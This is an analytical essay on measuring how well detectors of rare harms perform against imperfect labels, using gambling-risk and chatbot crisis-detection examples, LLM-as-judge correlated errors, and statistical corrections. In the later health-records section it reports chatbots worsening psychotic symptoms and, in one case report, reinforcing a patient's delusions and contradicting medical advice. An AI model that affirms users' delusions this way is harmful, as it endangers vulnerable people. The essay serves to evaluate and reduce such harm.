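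The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every case they read. People tend to overlook things they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If reviewers missed 30% of the cases they read, the 5,000 checks would provide only as much evidence as 3,500 perfect ones. The upper limit on cases missed by the detector would rise from 600 to about 855, and its lowest plausible sensitivity would fall to 61%.

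Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested remedies on a medical crowdsourcing platform. They kept positives at 20% of the unlabelled items, but set them at either 20% or 50% of the practice items on which raters got feedback. They also varied how raters gave their answers. They recommend adjusting the share of positives in the feedback, asking raters for probabilities instead of yes or no, and then recalibrating the answers. An auditor could also slip known cases into the review pile to measure how many the reviewers miss, although known cases are likely to be more obvious than the rest.

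Stamatis and colleagues carried out an audit of this kind on Ash. (Four of the six authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI.) A language model screened 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians read those that it flagged but the app's own classifier had not. They confirmed 80 cases. In three of them, the chatbot had given no crisis resources. Because this method can't find cases that both detectors miss, the researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without telling them how the language model had rated each one.

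The clinicians found six cases among the 600. The language model had flagged all six, along with five other conversations. Its measured sensitivity was 100%, but with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 54%. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six conversations.

Stamatis and colleagues use the rule of three to conclude that the chatbot failed in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the conversations contained any risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean failing in about half of those. The limit is loose because the sample was small. On a general chatbot with a base rate of 0.15%, 600 random conversations would probably contain one case or none.

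### Using language models as raters

Dobi and colleagues estimate that using a language model as the rater cut Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold. But the rater is also a detector, so the base rate affects its labels in the same way. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the rater wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations it flags will be false. Missed violations distort the measured rate much less, since missing 10% of them lowers it by only a tenth.

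Researchers can correct for these errors if they know how often the rater makes them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw rate from a language-model rater is generally biased unless the rater is perfect. The standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, is:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a rater with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate marks 0.235% of users as cases. The formula gives (0.235% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

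In practice, the company has to estimate the false-alarm rate. If clinicians check 5,000 harmless conversations and find that the rater wrongly flagged five, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.03% to 0.23%. The corrected share of cases could then be from almost zero to 0.23%. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their human checks around the number of harmless items. They draw those items with the same sampling method as the main estimate, because examples chosen for convenience could give the wrong error rates.

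The choice of model also matters. For one of Pinterest's policies, the sensitivity of individual models ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above. A majority vote of three model ratings came within 5 points of the reviewer's sensitivity.

Newer methods combine human and model labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference, for instance, calculates a rate from the model's labels over the whole sample, then adjusts it by the average difference between human and model labels in a random subset. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compares several such methods with using only human labels or only model labels.

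It is unclear how well these methods work for rare cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested six estimators in simulations with 2,000 items and about 20 to 200 human labels, but at least 10% of the items were cases. If only 0.15% were cases, 2,000 items would contain about three, and 200 human labels would usually include none. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate how many human labels a study needs, and concludes that experts' ratings remain the standard for judging a model's ratings in mental health.

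A benchmark needs correct labels for individual conversations as well as a correct overall rate, so clinicians should reread everything the model marks as a case. In a random sample of 67,000 users with 100 cases, the rater described above would mark about 157 people, 90 of them correctly. Clinicians could feasibly read those 157 people's conversations and remove the 67 false alarms. The ten cases the rater missed would still be labeled non-cases, and a detector built on a similar model could get credit for missing them too.

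## Scoring a detector against labels that are partly wrong

When some labels are wrong, a detector can lose points for correct flags and gain points for mistakes. How much this matters depends on whether the detector tends to be wrong about the same people as the labels. If it does, the worst detector in the test can get the highest score. Otherwise, good detectors score lower than they should but usually still beat bad ones.

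### When the two kinds of error are unrelated

In a group of 10,000 customers like those in PwC's survey, 635 would be problem gamblers. The label is self-exclusion, which applies to 127 of the problem gamblers and 283 of the other customers. Detector A flags 80% of problem gamblers and 10% of everyone else. Within each group, it flags self-excluders at the same rate as the rest, which statisticians call conditional independence.

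| | Customers | Flagged by A |
|---|---|---|
| Problem gambler, has self-excluded | 127 | 102 |
| Problem gambler, has never self-excluded | 508 | 406 |
| Other customer, has self-excluded | 283 | 28 |
| Other customer, has never self-excluded | 9,082 | 908 |

A flags 130 of the 410 self-excluders, so its sensitivity looks like 32% instead of 80%. In general:

apparent sensitivity = (share of labelled cases that are real × true sensitivity) + (share that are not × false-alarm rate)

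Here this is 31% × 80% + 69% × 10%, or 32%. Similarly:

apparent specificity = (share of labelled non-cases that are real × true specificity) + (share that are not × share of cases missed)

This gives 94.7% × 90% + 5.3% × 20%, or 86%, against a true specificity of 90%.

A perfect detector would have an apparent sensitivity of only 31%. Detector A scores slightly higher because its false alarms happen to include 28 self-excluders. Ranking detectors by sensitivity alone can therefore put a worse detector above a better one, even when the errors are unrelated.

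Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is a safer measure here. Detector A's true index is 0.70 and its apparent index is 0.18. These label errors multiply the index by the same 0.26 for every detector whose own errors are unrelated to them. If another detector found 60% of problem gamblers with the same 10% false-alarm rate, its index would fall from 0.50 to 0.13 and it would still rank below A.

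Even labels that are mostly right limit the score a good detector can get. When Nelson and colleagues tested Verily's crisis detector on messages from a public dataset, two clinicians first checked the existing labels and changed 55 of the 794, 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe. If the clinicians were right every time, a perfect detector would have scored only about 93% on both sensitivity and specificity against the old labels.

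Label errors distort a detector's scores more when cases are rare. Sensitivity and specificity don't normally depend on the base rate, but *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that they do when the labels contain errors. For example, the invented helpline-click label had a precision of only 1% at a base rate of 0.15%. Detector A's apparent sensitivity against that label would be 11%, barely above its false-alarm rate.

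### When the detector repeats the label's mistakes

Detector B flags 70% of self-excluders and 10% of everyone else, whether or not they have a gambling problem. A developer could build a similar detector by accident, because a model trained to predict self-exclusion may learn to recognize people who use protection tools. Earlier limits and exclusions were among the best predictors of self-exclusion in the six-country study by Hopfgartner and colleagues.

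| | A, scored against self-exclusion | B, scored against self-exclusion | A, true | B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 32% | 70% | 80% | 22% |
| Specificity | 86% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Precision | 9% | 23% | 35% | 11% |

B scores better than A on all three measures when judged against the label, but worse on all three when judged against the truth. It finds 89 of the 127 problem gamblers who have self-excluded but only 51 of the 508 who haven't, a total of 140 of 635, or 22%. An operator that trusted the benchmark and bought B would miss 368 problem gamblers whom A would have found, very probably including Ben.

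The reversal happens because B makes many of the same errors as the label. It wrongly flags many of the people the label wrongly marks and misses most of the people the label misses, and the benchmark counts these shared errors as correct.

More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. With 410 self-excluders, the 95% confidence interval for B's sensitivity runs from about 65% to 74%. With 41,000, it would run from 69.6% to 70.4%, but the estimate would still be of how often B flags self-excluders. Only information about which self-excluders are problem gamblers, and which problem gamblers never self-exclude, could move the estimate towards 22%.

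This also matters for detectors less extreme than B. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a reference test finds half of the true cases and never raises a false alarm. A new test that truly finds 80% of cases also appears to find 80% if its errors are unrelated to the reference test's errors. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, the new test appears to find 96%.

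### Labels made by keywords or language models

Chatbot benchmarks can produce the same reversal. Suppose 100 users express suicidal thoughts, 60 explicitly and 40 by implication, and a keyword list labels all the explicit cases and none of the implicit ones. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) gives "The world would be better off without me" as an example of an implicit statement. A list built from words such as "kill" and "suicide" would miss it.

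| | Explicit cases found | Implicit cases found | Apparent sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 57 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 95% | 59% |
| Detector D | 51 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 85% | 83% |

C wins because, like the keyword list, it misses implicit cases. D also loses precision, because the benchmark counts its 32 correct flags on implicit cases as false alarms.

The result would be the same if a language model supplied the labels and missed the same 40 people. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested struggled with implicit suicidal intent. Those models, which include Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the best, and newer ones may miss less. But the benchmark can still be wrong with a very good rater if the detectors share its few errors.

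The most direct evidence that model-made labels can reverse which system scores higher comes from web search. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared search rankings made by language models with perfect rankings built from human relevance labels. On one dataset, the perfect ranking scored 0.892 against the human labels and the best language-model ranking scored 0.747. When a Gemini model supplied the labels instead, the perfect ranking scored 0.864 and the language-model ranking scored 0.947. The best ranker was also a Gemini model, but six older language-model systems also scored above the perfect ranking on the Gemini labels.

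The experiment shows that the choice of labeller can decide which kind of system scores best. The perfect ranking was bound to do well on the human labels because it was built from them, so the results can't show who was right about any particular document. Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge favoured text written by AI, which suggests that the bias came from how the models judge relevance.

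Model-made labels don't always distort a comparison this badly. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of Portuguese-language search, they were good enough to compare systems on measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top, but not on simpler measures such as the share of the first ten results that were relevant.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how shared errors favour some systems over others. When two of the 71 models tested both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same one of its three wrong options 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Kim and colleagues then scored each model by treating another model's answers as correct. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models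 because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A benchmark labelled by last year's model might penalize this year's better detector in the same way.

Using models from several companies as raters may not do much to prevent shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By one measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies as among three Gemini models.

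Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised this measure from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was slightly more accurate than the mixed panel's (93.3% against 91.5%), because the small models made many more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of automated judge shared errors with language models, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of those errors.

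None of these experiments tested crisis detectors, but at least one crisis benchmark has the same structure. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) tried three models on 206 messages that people had labelled, and picked gpt-4o-mini because it agreed best with the human labels. gpt-4o-mini then sorted the 2,046 test messages into six types of crisis or none. They used these labels in a test of chatbot replies from five models, including gpt-4o-mini. If anyone used the same labels to compare detectors, gpt-4o-mini with the same instructions would score nearly perfectly because it produced the labels.

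*CRADLE Bench* (2025) avoids this by using labels from a group of models for its training set and labels from clinicians for the benchmark. Detectors trained on the model-made labels may still pick up the models' weaknesses. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), both the labelling model and the smaller classifier trained on its labels did badly on rare categories. The benchmark could reveal such weaknesses because clinicians labelled its test set.

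A benchmark can also favour a detector that shares its definition of a crisis. On Verily's own messages, which cover eight kinds of crisis including neglect and eating disorders, Verily's detector had a sensitivity of 99%, compared with 42% for OpenAI's general-purpose filter. On the public dataset, which was limited to suicide and self-harm, the figures were 98% and 88%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the rival filters weren't designed for all of Verily's categories. This probably explains much of the larger gap on Verily's messages.

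### Correcting the scores with known label error rates

If the errors are unrelated and we know how accurate the label is, we can work backwards to the detector's true sensitivity. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, recommend a formula by Staquet and colleagues for this situation:

true sensitivity = (people flagged × label specificity − flagged people without the label) ÷ (people with the label − everyone × label's false-alarm rate)

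Self-exclusion has a specificity of 96.98% in the example. For Detector A, the formula gives (1,401 − 1,315) ÷ (410 − 302), or 80%, which is correct. For Detector B, it gives (1,208 − 959) ÷ (410 − 302), or 231%.

An analyst who gets an impossible result can at least tell that something is wrong. A milder version of B, which flags 20% of self-excluders and 10% of everyone else, finds only 12% of problem gamblers, but its corrected sensitivity would be a plausible 47%. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the formula worked well when the errors were unrelated and failed when they were substantially correlated.

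The formula can also give impossible values when fewer than 10% of people are cases, as here. It subtracts the expected number of false labels from the actual number of labels, and these numbers are close when most labels are false. If the analyst assumed a specificity of 96% instead of 97% for self-exclusion, Detector A's corrected sensitivity would rise from 80% to 721%.

### Correcting the base rate

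The Rogan-Gladen formula from the previous section does the same kind of correction for the base rate. It comes from solving this equation for the true rate:

share flagged = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a chatbot company's detector flags 0.25% of users and has a sensitivity of 90%. The result depends heavily on specificity.

| Specificity | Calculation | True rate |
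|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | (0.25% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) | 0.17% |
| 99.8% | (0.25% − 0.2%) ÷ (90% − 0.2%) | 0.06% |
| 99.7% | (0.25% − 0.3%) ÷ (90% − 0.3%) | below zero |

On a service with 800 million weekly users, the first two rows would mean about 1.3 million and 450,000 people. To find out which is right, the company has to measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, which would take roughly 20,000 harmless conversations.

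Recent studies have run into these limits. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction could recover these defects because there were no flags to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of items, its measured false-alarm rate. This is sensible, but such a zero isn't evidence that there were no cases.

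Even when the formula gives a sensible answer, the company may get a more precise estimate without it. It needs human labels to measure the detector's error rates, but it could instead use them to estimate the base rate directly from a random sample of users. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a condition for when the corrected estimate is more precise. With a base rate of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 90%, the detector needs a specificity of about 99.9%. At 99.8%, the company would get a more precise estimate by counting the cases its human raters find in the random sample.

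The formula also assumes that error rates measured on one group apply to the group under study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where they don't. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an automated judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Applying a Rogan-Gladen correction, with error rates measured on one model's answers and reused for the other, widened this false gap to 33 points. The judge marked Gemma's answers far less accurately than Qwen's, so one set of error rates could not be right for both.

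A chatbot company that wants to compare harm among teenagers and adults should measure its detector's errors separately for each group. Teenagers may use slang that the detector misses, so correcting their results with error rates measured on adults could underestimate how many teenagers are harmed.

### Comparing several imperfect labels

A latent class model can estimate error rates without any perfect label. It assumes that each person has a hidden true state and that several imperfect labels depend on it. Fitting the model means searching for the base rate and error rates that best explain how often each combination of labels occurs.

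Suppose every customer has three yes-or-no labels. There are eight possible combinations, and the shares of customers with each one must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. If the three labels' errors are unrelated to one another, this is just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns, which are the base rate and each label's sensitivity and specificity. With only two labels, the data supply three numbers for five unknowns.

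If the labels' errors may be related, there are too many unknowns to estimate from three labels. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* handles this in a bowel cancer example where patients took the same screening test twice. It assumes that both uses of the test have the same error rates, that their errors may be related to each other but not to those of the cancer records, and that the records contain no false diagnoses. These assumptions may be reasonable for cancer records, but self-exclusion records contain false cases.

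The method can fail badly with the detectors in the gambling example. Suppose an analyst uses self-exclusion, A's flags and B's flags as the three labels. B responds only to self-exclusion, so the hidden state that best explains the data is self-exclusion. The analyst would then estimate that 4.1% of customers are problem gamblers, that self-exclusion identifies them perfectly, and that B finds 70% of them and A 32%. The model would match the observed combinations of labels exactly, so checking its fit would not expose the error.

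Labels from different sources are less likely to share errors. A questionnaire, a bank record and a clinician's interview can all be wrong, but usually for different reasons. Three language models reading the same transcript are a much worse choice, given the shared errors that Hossain and colleagues found.

### Treating unlabelled people as unknown

In learning from positive and unlabelled data, the developer treats the labelled people as cases and everyone else as a mixture of cases and non-cases.

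The simplest version assumes that everyone labelled is a true case and that the labelled cases are a random sample of all true cases. If 20% of problem gamblers self-excluded, and nobody else did, a customer's chance of self-excluding would be 20% of their chance of being a problem gambler. A customer with a 10% chance of self-excluding would have a 50% chance of being a problem gambler.

The same assumptions allow a fair test of a detector. If the 127 problem gamblers were the only people who had self-excluded, A would flag 102 of them, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. These 102 would be a fifth of all the problem gamblers A flags, so about 508 of the 1,444 people it flags would be problem gamblers, a precision of 35%.

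The analyst has to know what share of cases have a label. *Should Voluntary "Self-Exclusion" by Gamblers be used as a Proxy Measure* cites an Australian estimate that the number of active self-exclusions was 10% to 20% of the number of problem gamblers. Using 10% instead of 20% would double A's estimated precision to 70%.

Self-exclusion violates both assumptions in practice, because 283 of the labels are false and people who ask to be blocked are unlikely to be typical problem gamblers. Removing the false labels would correct A's sensitivity to 80%, but B would still score 70%, because it flags 89 of the 127 remaining people. Only a more representative set of labelled cases would show that 70% overstates B's sensitivity.

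A chatbot company could remove most false labels by using only conversations that clinicians have confirmed as cases. But if staff found those conversations with a keyword search, the confirmed cases still wouldn't be a random sample of all cases.

### Using a small trusted sample

Researchers can settle the comparison between A and B by carefully establishing the true state of a random sample of people. Suppose they interview 1,000 randomly chosen customers. About 64 will be problem gamblers, of whom A will flag about 51 and B about 14. The confidence intervals for the share flagged are wide, roughly 68% to 89% for A and 13% to 34% for B, but they don't overlap, so these 64 cases are more useful for comparing A and B than 41,000 self-exclusion records.

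Prediction-powered inference combines such a sample with a detector's output on everyone else. For the base rate, the calculation is:

estimated rate = share flagged among everyone + (share of true cases in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose A flags 14.4% of a million customers. If 6.4% of the sample are true cases and A flags 14.4% of it, A overstates the rate by 8 percentage points, and subtracting those from 14.4% gives an estimate of 6.4%. This works whatever A's errors are related to, because the researchers measure the errors' overall effect directly instead of deriving it from assumed error rates.

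Using the detector's output can make the estimate less precise. 1,000 interviews alone give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Adding A's flags in this way increases it to 2.0, because A's many false alarms add noise. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the detector less weight when it is unreliable, which would reduce the margin to about 1.3.

PPI++ also correctly put Gemma ahead in Fiedler's biology example, where he used separate trusted labels for each model. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its 95% confidence interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, excluded that value.

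The trusted sample also needs to represent the whole population. Adding extra cases to it changes the average difference between the two sets of labels, so the basic formula gives the wrong answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works with such a sample if the detector's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference works with it only if researchers weight each person according to their chance of selection, as in stratified sampling.

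Because cases are rare, a chatbot company has to label many users to build a trusted sample. With a base rate of 0.15%, finding 64 cases in a random sample would take about 43,000 users, though stratified sampling can reduce that number. Clinicians can usually label explicit statements of suicidal intent reliably, but if the target is whether Dana is in danger, their reading of her messages is another imperfect label.

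## Checking the benchmark against independent evidence and sharing it

Even a clinician's reading is an imperfect label, but designers can still check how much a good score depends on the particular people and labels they used. They can test the detector against a different kind of label, on later data, on another platform and on separate groups of users. They can also compare its flags with harm recorded by people outside the company. A detector that passes all these checks could still be wrong, but a large drop in score on any of them is a reason not to rely on the original score.

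### A second kind of label

Scoring detectors against a second label can reverse their ranking. Detector B beat Detector A on self-exclusion records, but interviews with a random sample of customers would show that A is much better.

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, ran a check of this kind on text. They trained four models to recognize people with schizophrenia from their posts, three using proxy labels from Twitter and one using patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. They then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people from the same clinical study.

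| Cases used for training | Number | AUC on similar data | AUC on patients | Patients flagged | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a schizophrenia support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| People who wrote that they had a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| People whose statements psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
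| Diagnosed patients | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

The model trained on followers had the highest AUC on data like its own and the lowest on patients. An AUC of 0.20 is much worse than guessing, because it means the model scored the healthy person higher than the patient in four out of five pairs. A program that flagged all 29 people would have been 69% accurate, while the three models trained on proxy labels were 21%, 48% and 55% accurate.

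The posts suggest why. In the model trained on followers, words such as "mental", "health" and "illness" counted strongly towards schizophrenia, and swearing counted against it. It therefore flagged a healthy person who used "mentally ill" casually and missed a patient who swore a lot. The model trained on statements that psychiatrists had checked missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the models had learned how people write when they discuss schizophrenia openly on Twitter, which the patients in the study mostly didn't do.

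The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The test included only nine healthy people, so one different result would change the specificity by 11 percentage points. The datasets also differed in platform as well as label. The proxy data came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts by patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. The researchers justified combining the two sites by showing that people used similar language on both, but the words that separate cases from non-cases could still differ between the sites.

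The model trained on patients also had the advantage of learning from people recruited in the same way as those in the test. Because 83% of the patients had supplied Facebook data, compared with 58% of the healthy participants, the model could have scored somewhat higher just by recognizing Facebook posts.

Still, the experiment is the best evidence that proxy bias affects text as well as betting records. Using patients' own words didn't prevent the bias in these models, because the target was a condition that many patients never mention. If the target had been open discussion of schizophrenia, the same proxy labels might have been quite good.

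No direct replication appears to have been published, but later work suggests the same conclusion. *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, a systematic review, found that most studies reported good to excellent performance, but two with access to clinical diagnoses had the most conservative results. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) notes that tests of social media models in clinical settings are still limited. It also cites work by Harrigian and colleagues in which models trained on mental health forums relied on words such as "depressed" and "anxious".

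### Later dates and other platforms

The longest retest of a gambling detector comes from Loto-Québec's site. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* reports almost the same results for users recruited in 2019 and 2022. Sensitivity was 81.9% both times, and specificity rose from 72.2% to 73.9%.

These figures probably overstate the detector's stability. In *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models* (Murch, Kairouz and French, 2023), sensitivity and specificity both changed significantly when the researchers applied the existing models to the 11,258 people surveyed in 2022. Choosing new thresholds returned both measures to their earlier levels.

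A threshold can go out of date even when the ranking of customers stays the same. In an invented example, a detector flags 80 of 100 problem gamblers and 200 of 900 other customers. The site then introduces one-tap deposits, so everybody deposits more often and gets a higher risk score. At the old threshold, the detector now flags 90 problem gamblers and 400 others, and precision falls from 29% to 18%. The AUC hasn't changed, because the customers are still in the same order. The operator can fix this by raising the threshold, but it needs new PGSI answers to know how far.

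Murch and colleagues also found that the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of sensitivity, rose by 7 percentage points for a PGSI score of 8 or more. The rise may not mean the model improved, since the measure tends to rise when cases become more common. The researchers conclude that such models may still work adequately after 30 months. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a later review, cites the same retest as a warning that a model's validity can decay quickly. Both readings are defensible, because the models could still rank people but their thresholds needed replacing.

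Text detectors can also lose accuracy over time. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* describes a system that searches emergency department notes for cases of self-harm. Its sensitivity was 79% on notes from 2012 to 2017 and 76% on the same hospital's notes from 2018 to 2021. Most other measures stayed about the same overall, though precision dipped in mid-2019 and sensitivity in early 2020.

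Hospital staff write these notes in a fairly standard way, so the drop may be larger for chatbot conversations. Chatbot users pick up new slang, and they may write differently when the company replaces the chatbot's model. The company should therefore retest its detector after a major update and keep some older conversations in the test to distinguish changes in the detector from changes in the users.

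Moving a detector to another platform can remove some of its inputs. Australian gamblers can cancel a withdrawal and bet the money, but British rules prohibit this feature. A detector that relied heavily on cancelled withdrawals would lose that warning sign in Britain. In the six-country study of self-exclusion, the two lowest scores came from operators that weren't in the training data.

Messages on a new platform may cover subjects that were missing from a text detector's training data. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) found that a classifier trained only on sentences containing symptoms gave confident symptom scores to unrelated tweets, such as sports banter. A detector built from crisis conversations could make the same mistake with requests for recipes. Testing it on a random sample of ordinary messages from the new platform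 would reveal the problem with little effort, since most of those messages are easy to label.

### Different groups of users

A single overall score can hide poor performance in one group. Murch, Kairouz and French (2025), in *Comparing ‘fair’ machine learning models for detecting at-risk online gamblers*, used data from a Canadian gambling site to compare three ideas of fairness:

- leaving facts such as age and sex out of the model
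- making its error rates equal across groups
- making a given risk score mean the same risk in every group

They found that age and sex were related to problem gambling, and took this as evidence against leaving them out. Neither of the other approaches was better on every measure.

The two remaining goals conflict when one group has more cases. Suppose an operator has 1,000 younger customers, including 100 problem gamblers, and 1,000 older customers, including 20 problem gamblers. Its detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both groups.

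| | Cases flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger customers | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% |
| Older customers | 16 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 8% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag on a younger customer is about four times as likely to be correct. The operator could make flags equally reliable by using a higher threshold for older customers, but would then miss more of the older problem gamblers. If a benchmark publishes the counts for each group, an operator can see how many problem gamblers each choice would miss and how many other customers it would wrongly flag, though the benchmark can't determine which choice is fairer.

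In the survey by Murch and colleagues, Canadian gamblers who judged imaginary detectors disliked unequal error rates between age groups. On a seven-point scale, they rated a detector about 0.8 points less fair if it worked worse for older people, and about 0.7 points less fair if it worked worse for younger people.

If a test set contains 100 cases but only ten are women, and the detector finds eight of the ten, its sensitivity for women could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Designers who want to report on women separately therefore have to recruit more of them. Chatbot benchmarks need the same planning for teenagers and for people who write in languages other than English.

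### Harm recorded in health records

Evidence from outside the company is less circular than labels made from its own records. For gambling, it could come from bank data or treatment services. For chatbots, the most useful recent source is psychiatric records.

One study, published in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026, used the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians began the study after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. Lee's Korean article *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026) explains that the researchers searched clinical notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, narrowed the results to patients with a psychosis diagnosis, and read the notes of the 73 who remained.

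They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total. For 18 of these patients, the chatbot had amplified distorted beliefs they already held. For three, it seemed to have triggered symptoms when they had none before.

A Danish study used a similar search. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the search terms included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and matched 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* puts the number of patients in the records at about 54,000, so the 38 are about 0.07% of them.

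The Danish percentage is five times the American one, but the Danish study counted several kinds of harm, while the American study counted only psychotic symptoms. By coincidence, 0.07% is also OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's figure includes these users whether or not the chatbot harmed them, so the match doesn't confirm either estimate.

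All of these counts are probably too low, because a note mentions a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks. This is another case of verification bias. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of Danish notes describing possible harm rose over time, but the rise could reflect more harm, more chatbot use or more questions from clinicians.

Differences in which patients clinicians ask may also distort comparisons between patients. In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 affected patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with everyday chatbot use. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports the suggestion that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but clinicians may also ask new patients more questions about daily life.

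The notes also cannot establish that a chatbot caused the symptoms, because someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more as a result of being unwell. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, makes this point and adds that some patients disclose their chatbot use but not what they told the chatbot.

A detector's developer needs both a patient's diagnosis and their conversation with the chatbot. Shah and Morrin had both for one patient, whom they describe in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026). The patient, a man in his 30s, came to an emergency department after a week of escalating disturbance. Excerpts from his chats appeared to show the chatbot reinforcing his delusions and contradicting medical advice. A developer could run a detector on such a conversation to see at which message, if any, it raised a flag.

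Hospitals could move beyond single cases by asking recovering patients to donate their chat histories. If all 28 of Vanderbilt's patients did so and the detector flagged 20 of them, its sensitivity would be 71%, with a plausible range of about 51% to 87%. At Vanderbilt's rate, one hospital would need about 12 years to find 100 cases, so several would have to cooperate. The result would apply only to people who reached a psychiatrist and agreed to share their chats. Measuring specificity would also require donations from people without psychosis.

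### The benchmark proposed for gambling

Gambling researchers do not yet have a formal benchmark. The closest thing is the bwin data, which are old and come from a single operator. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement. Its co-authors include Percy, Murch and Heirene, who have all built detectors.

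The datasets in the proposed collection would differ in the length of play they cover (sessions, days or months), how much the customers gamble, and the type of gambling. Separating customers by how much they gamble would prevent inactive accounts from inflating a score, as they may have done in the Loto-Québec results.

One suggested dataset would contain only each customer's first seven days of activity, and the task would be to predict a PGSI score of 5 or more six months later. It could include people like Erik, who lost £3,000 in his first weekend, if they still answered a questionnaire six months after blocking their accounts.

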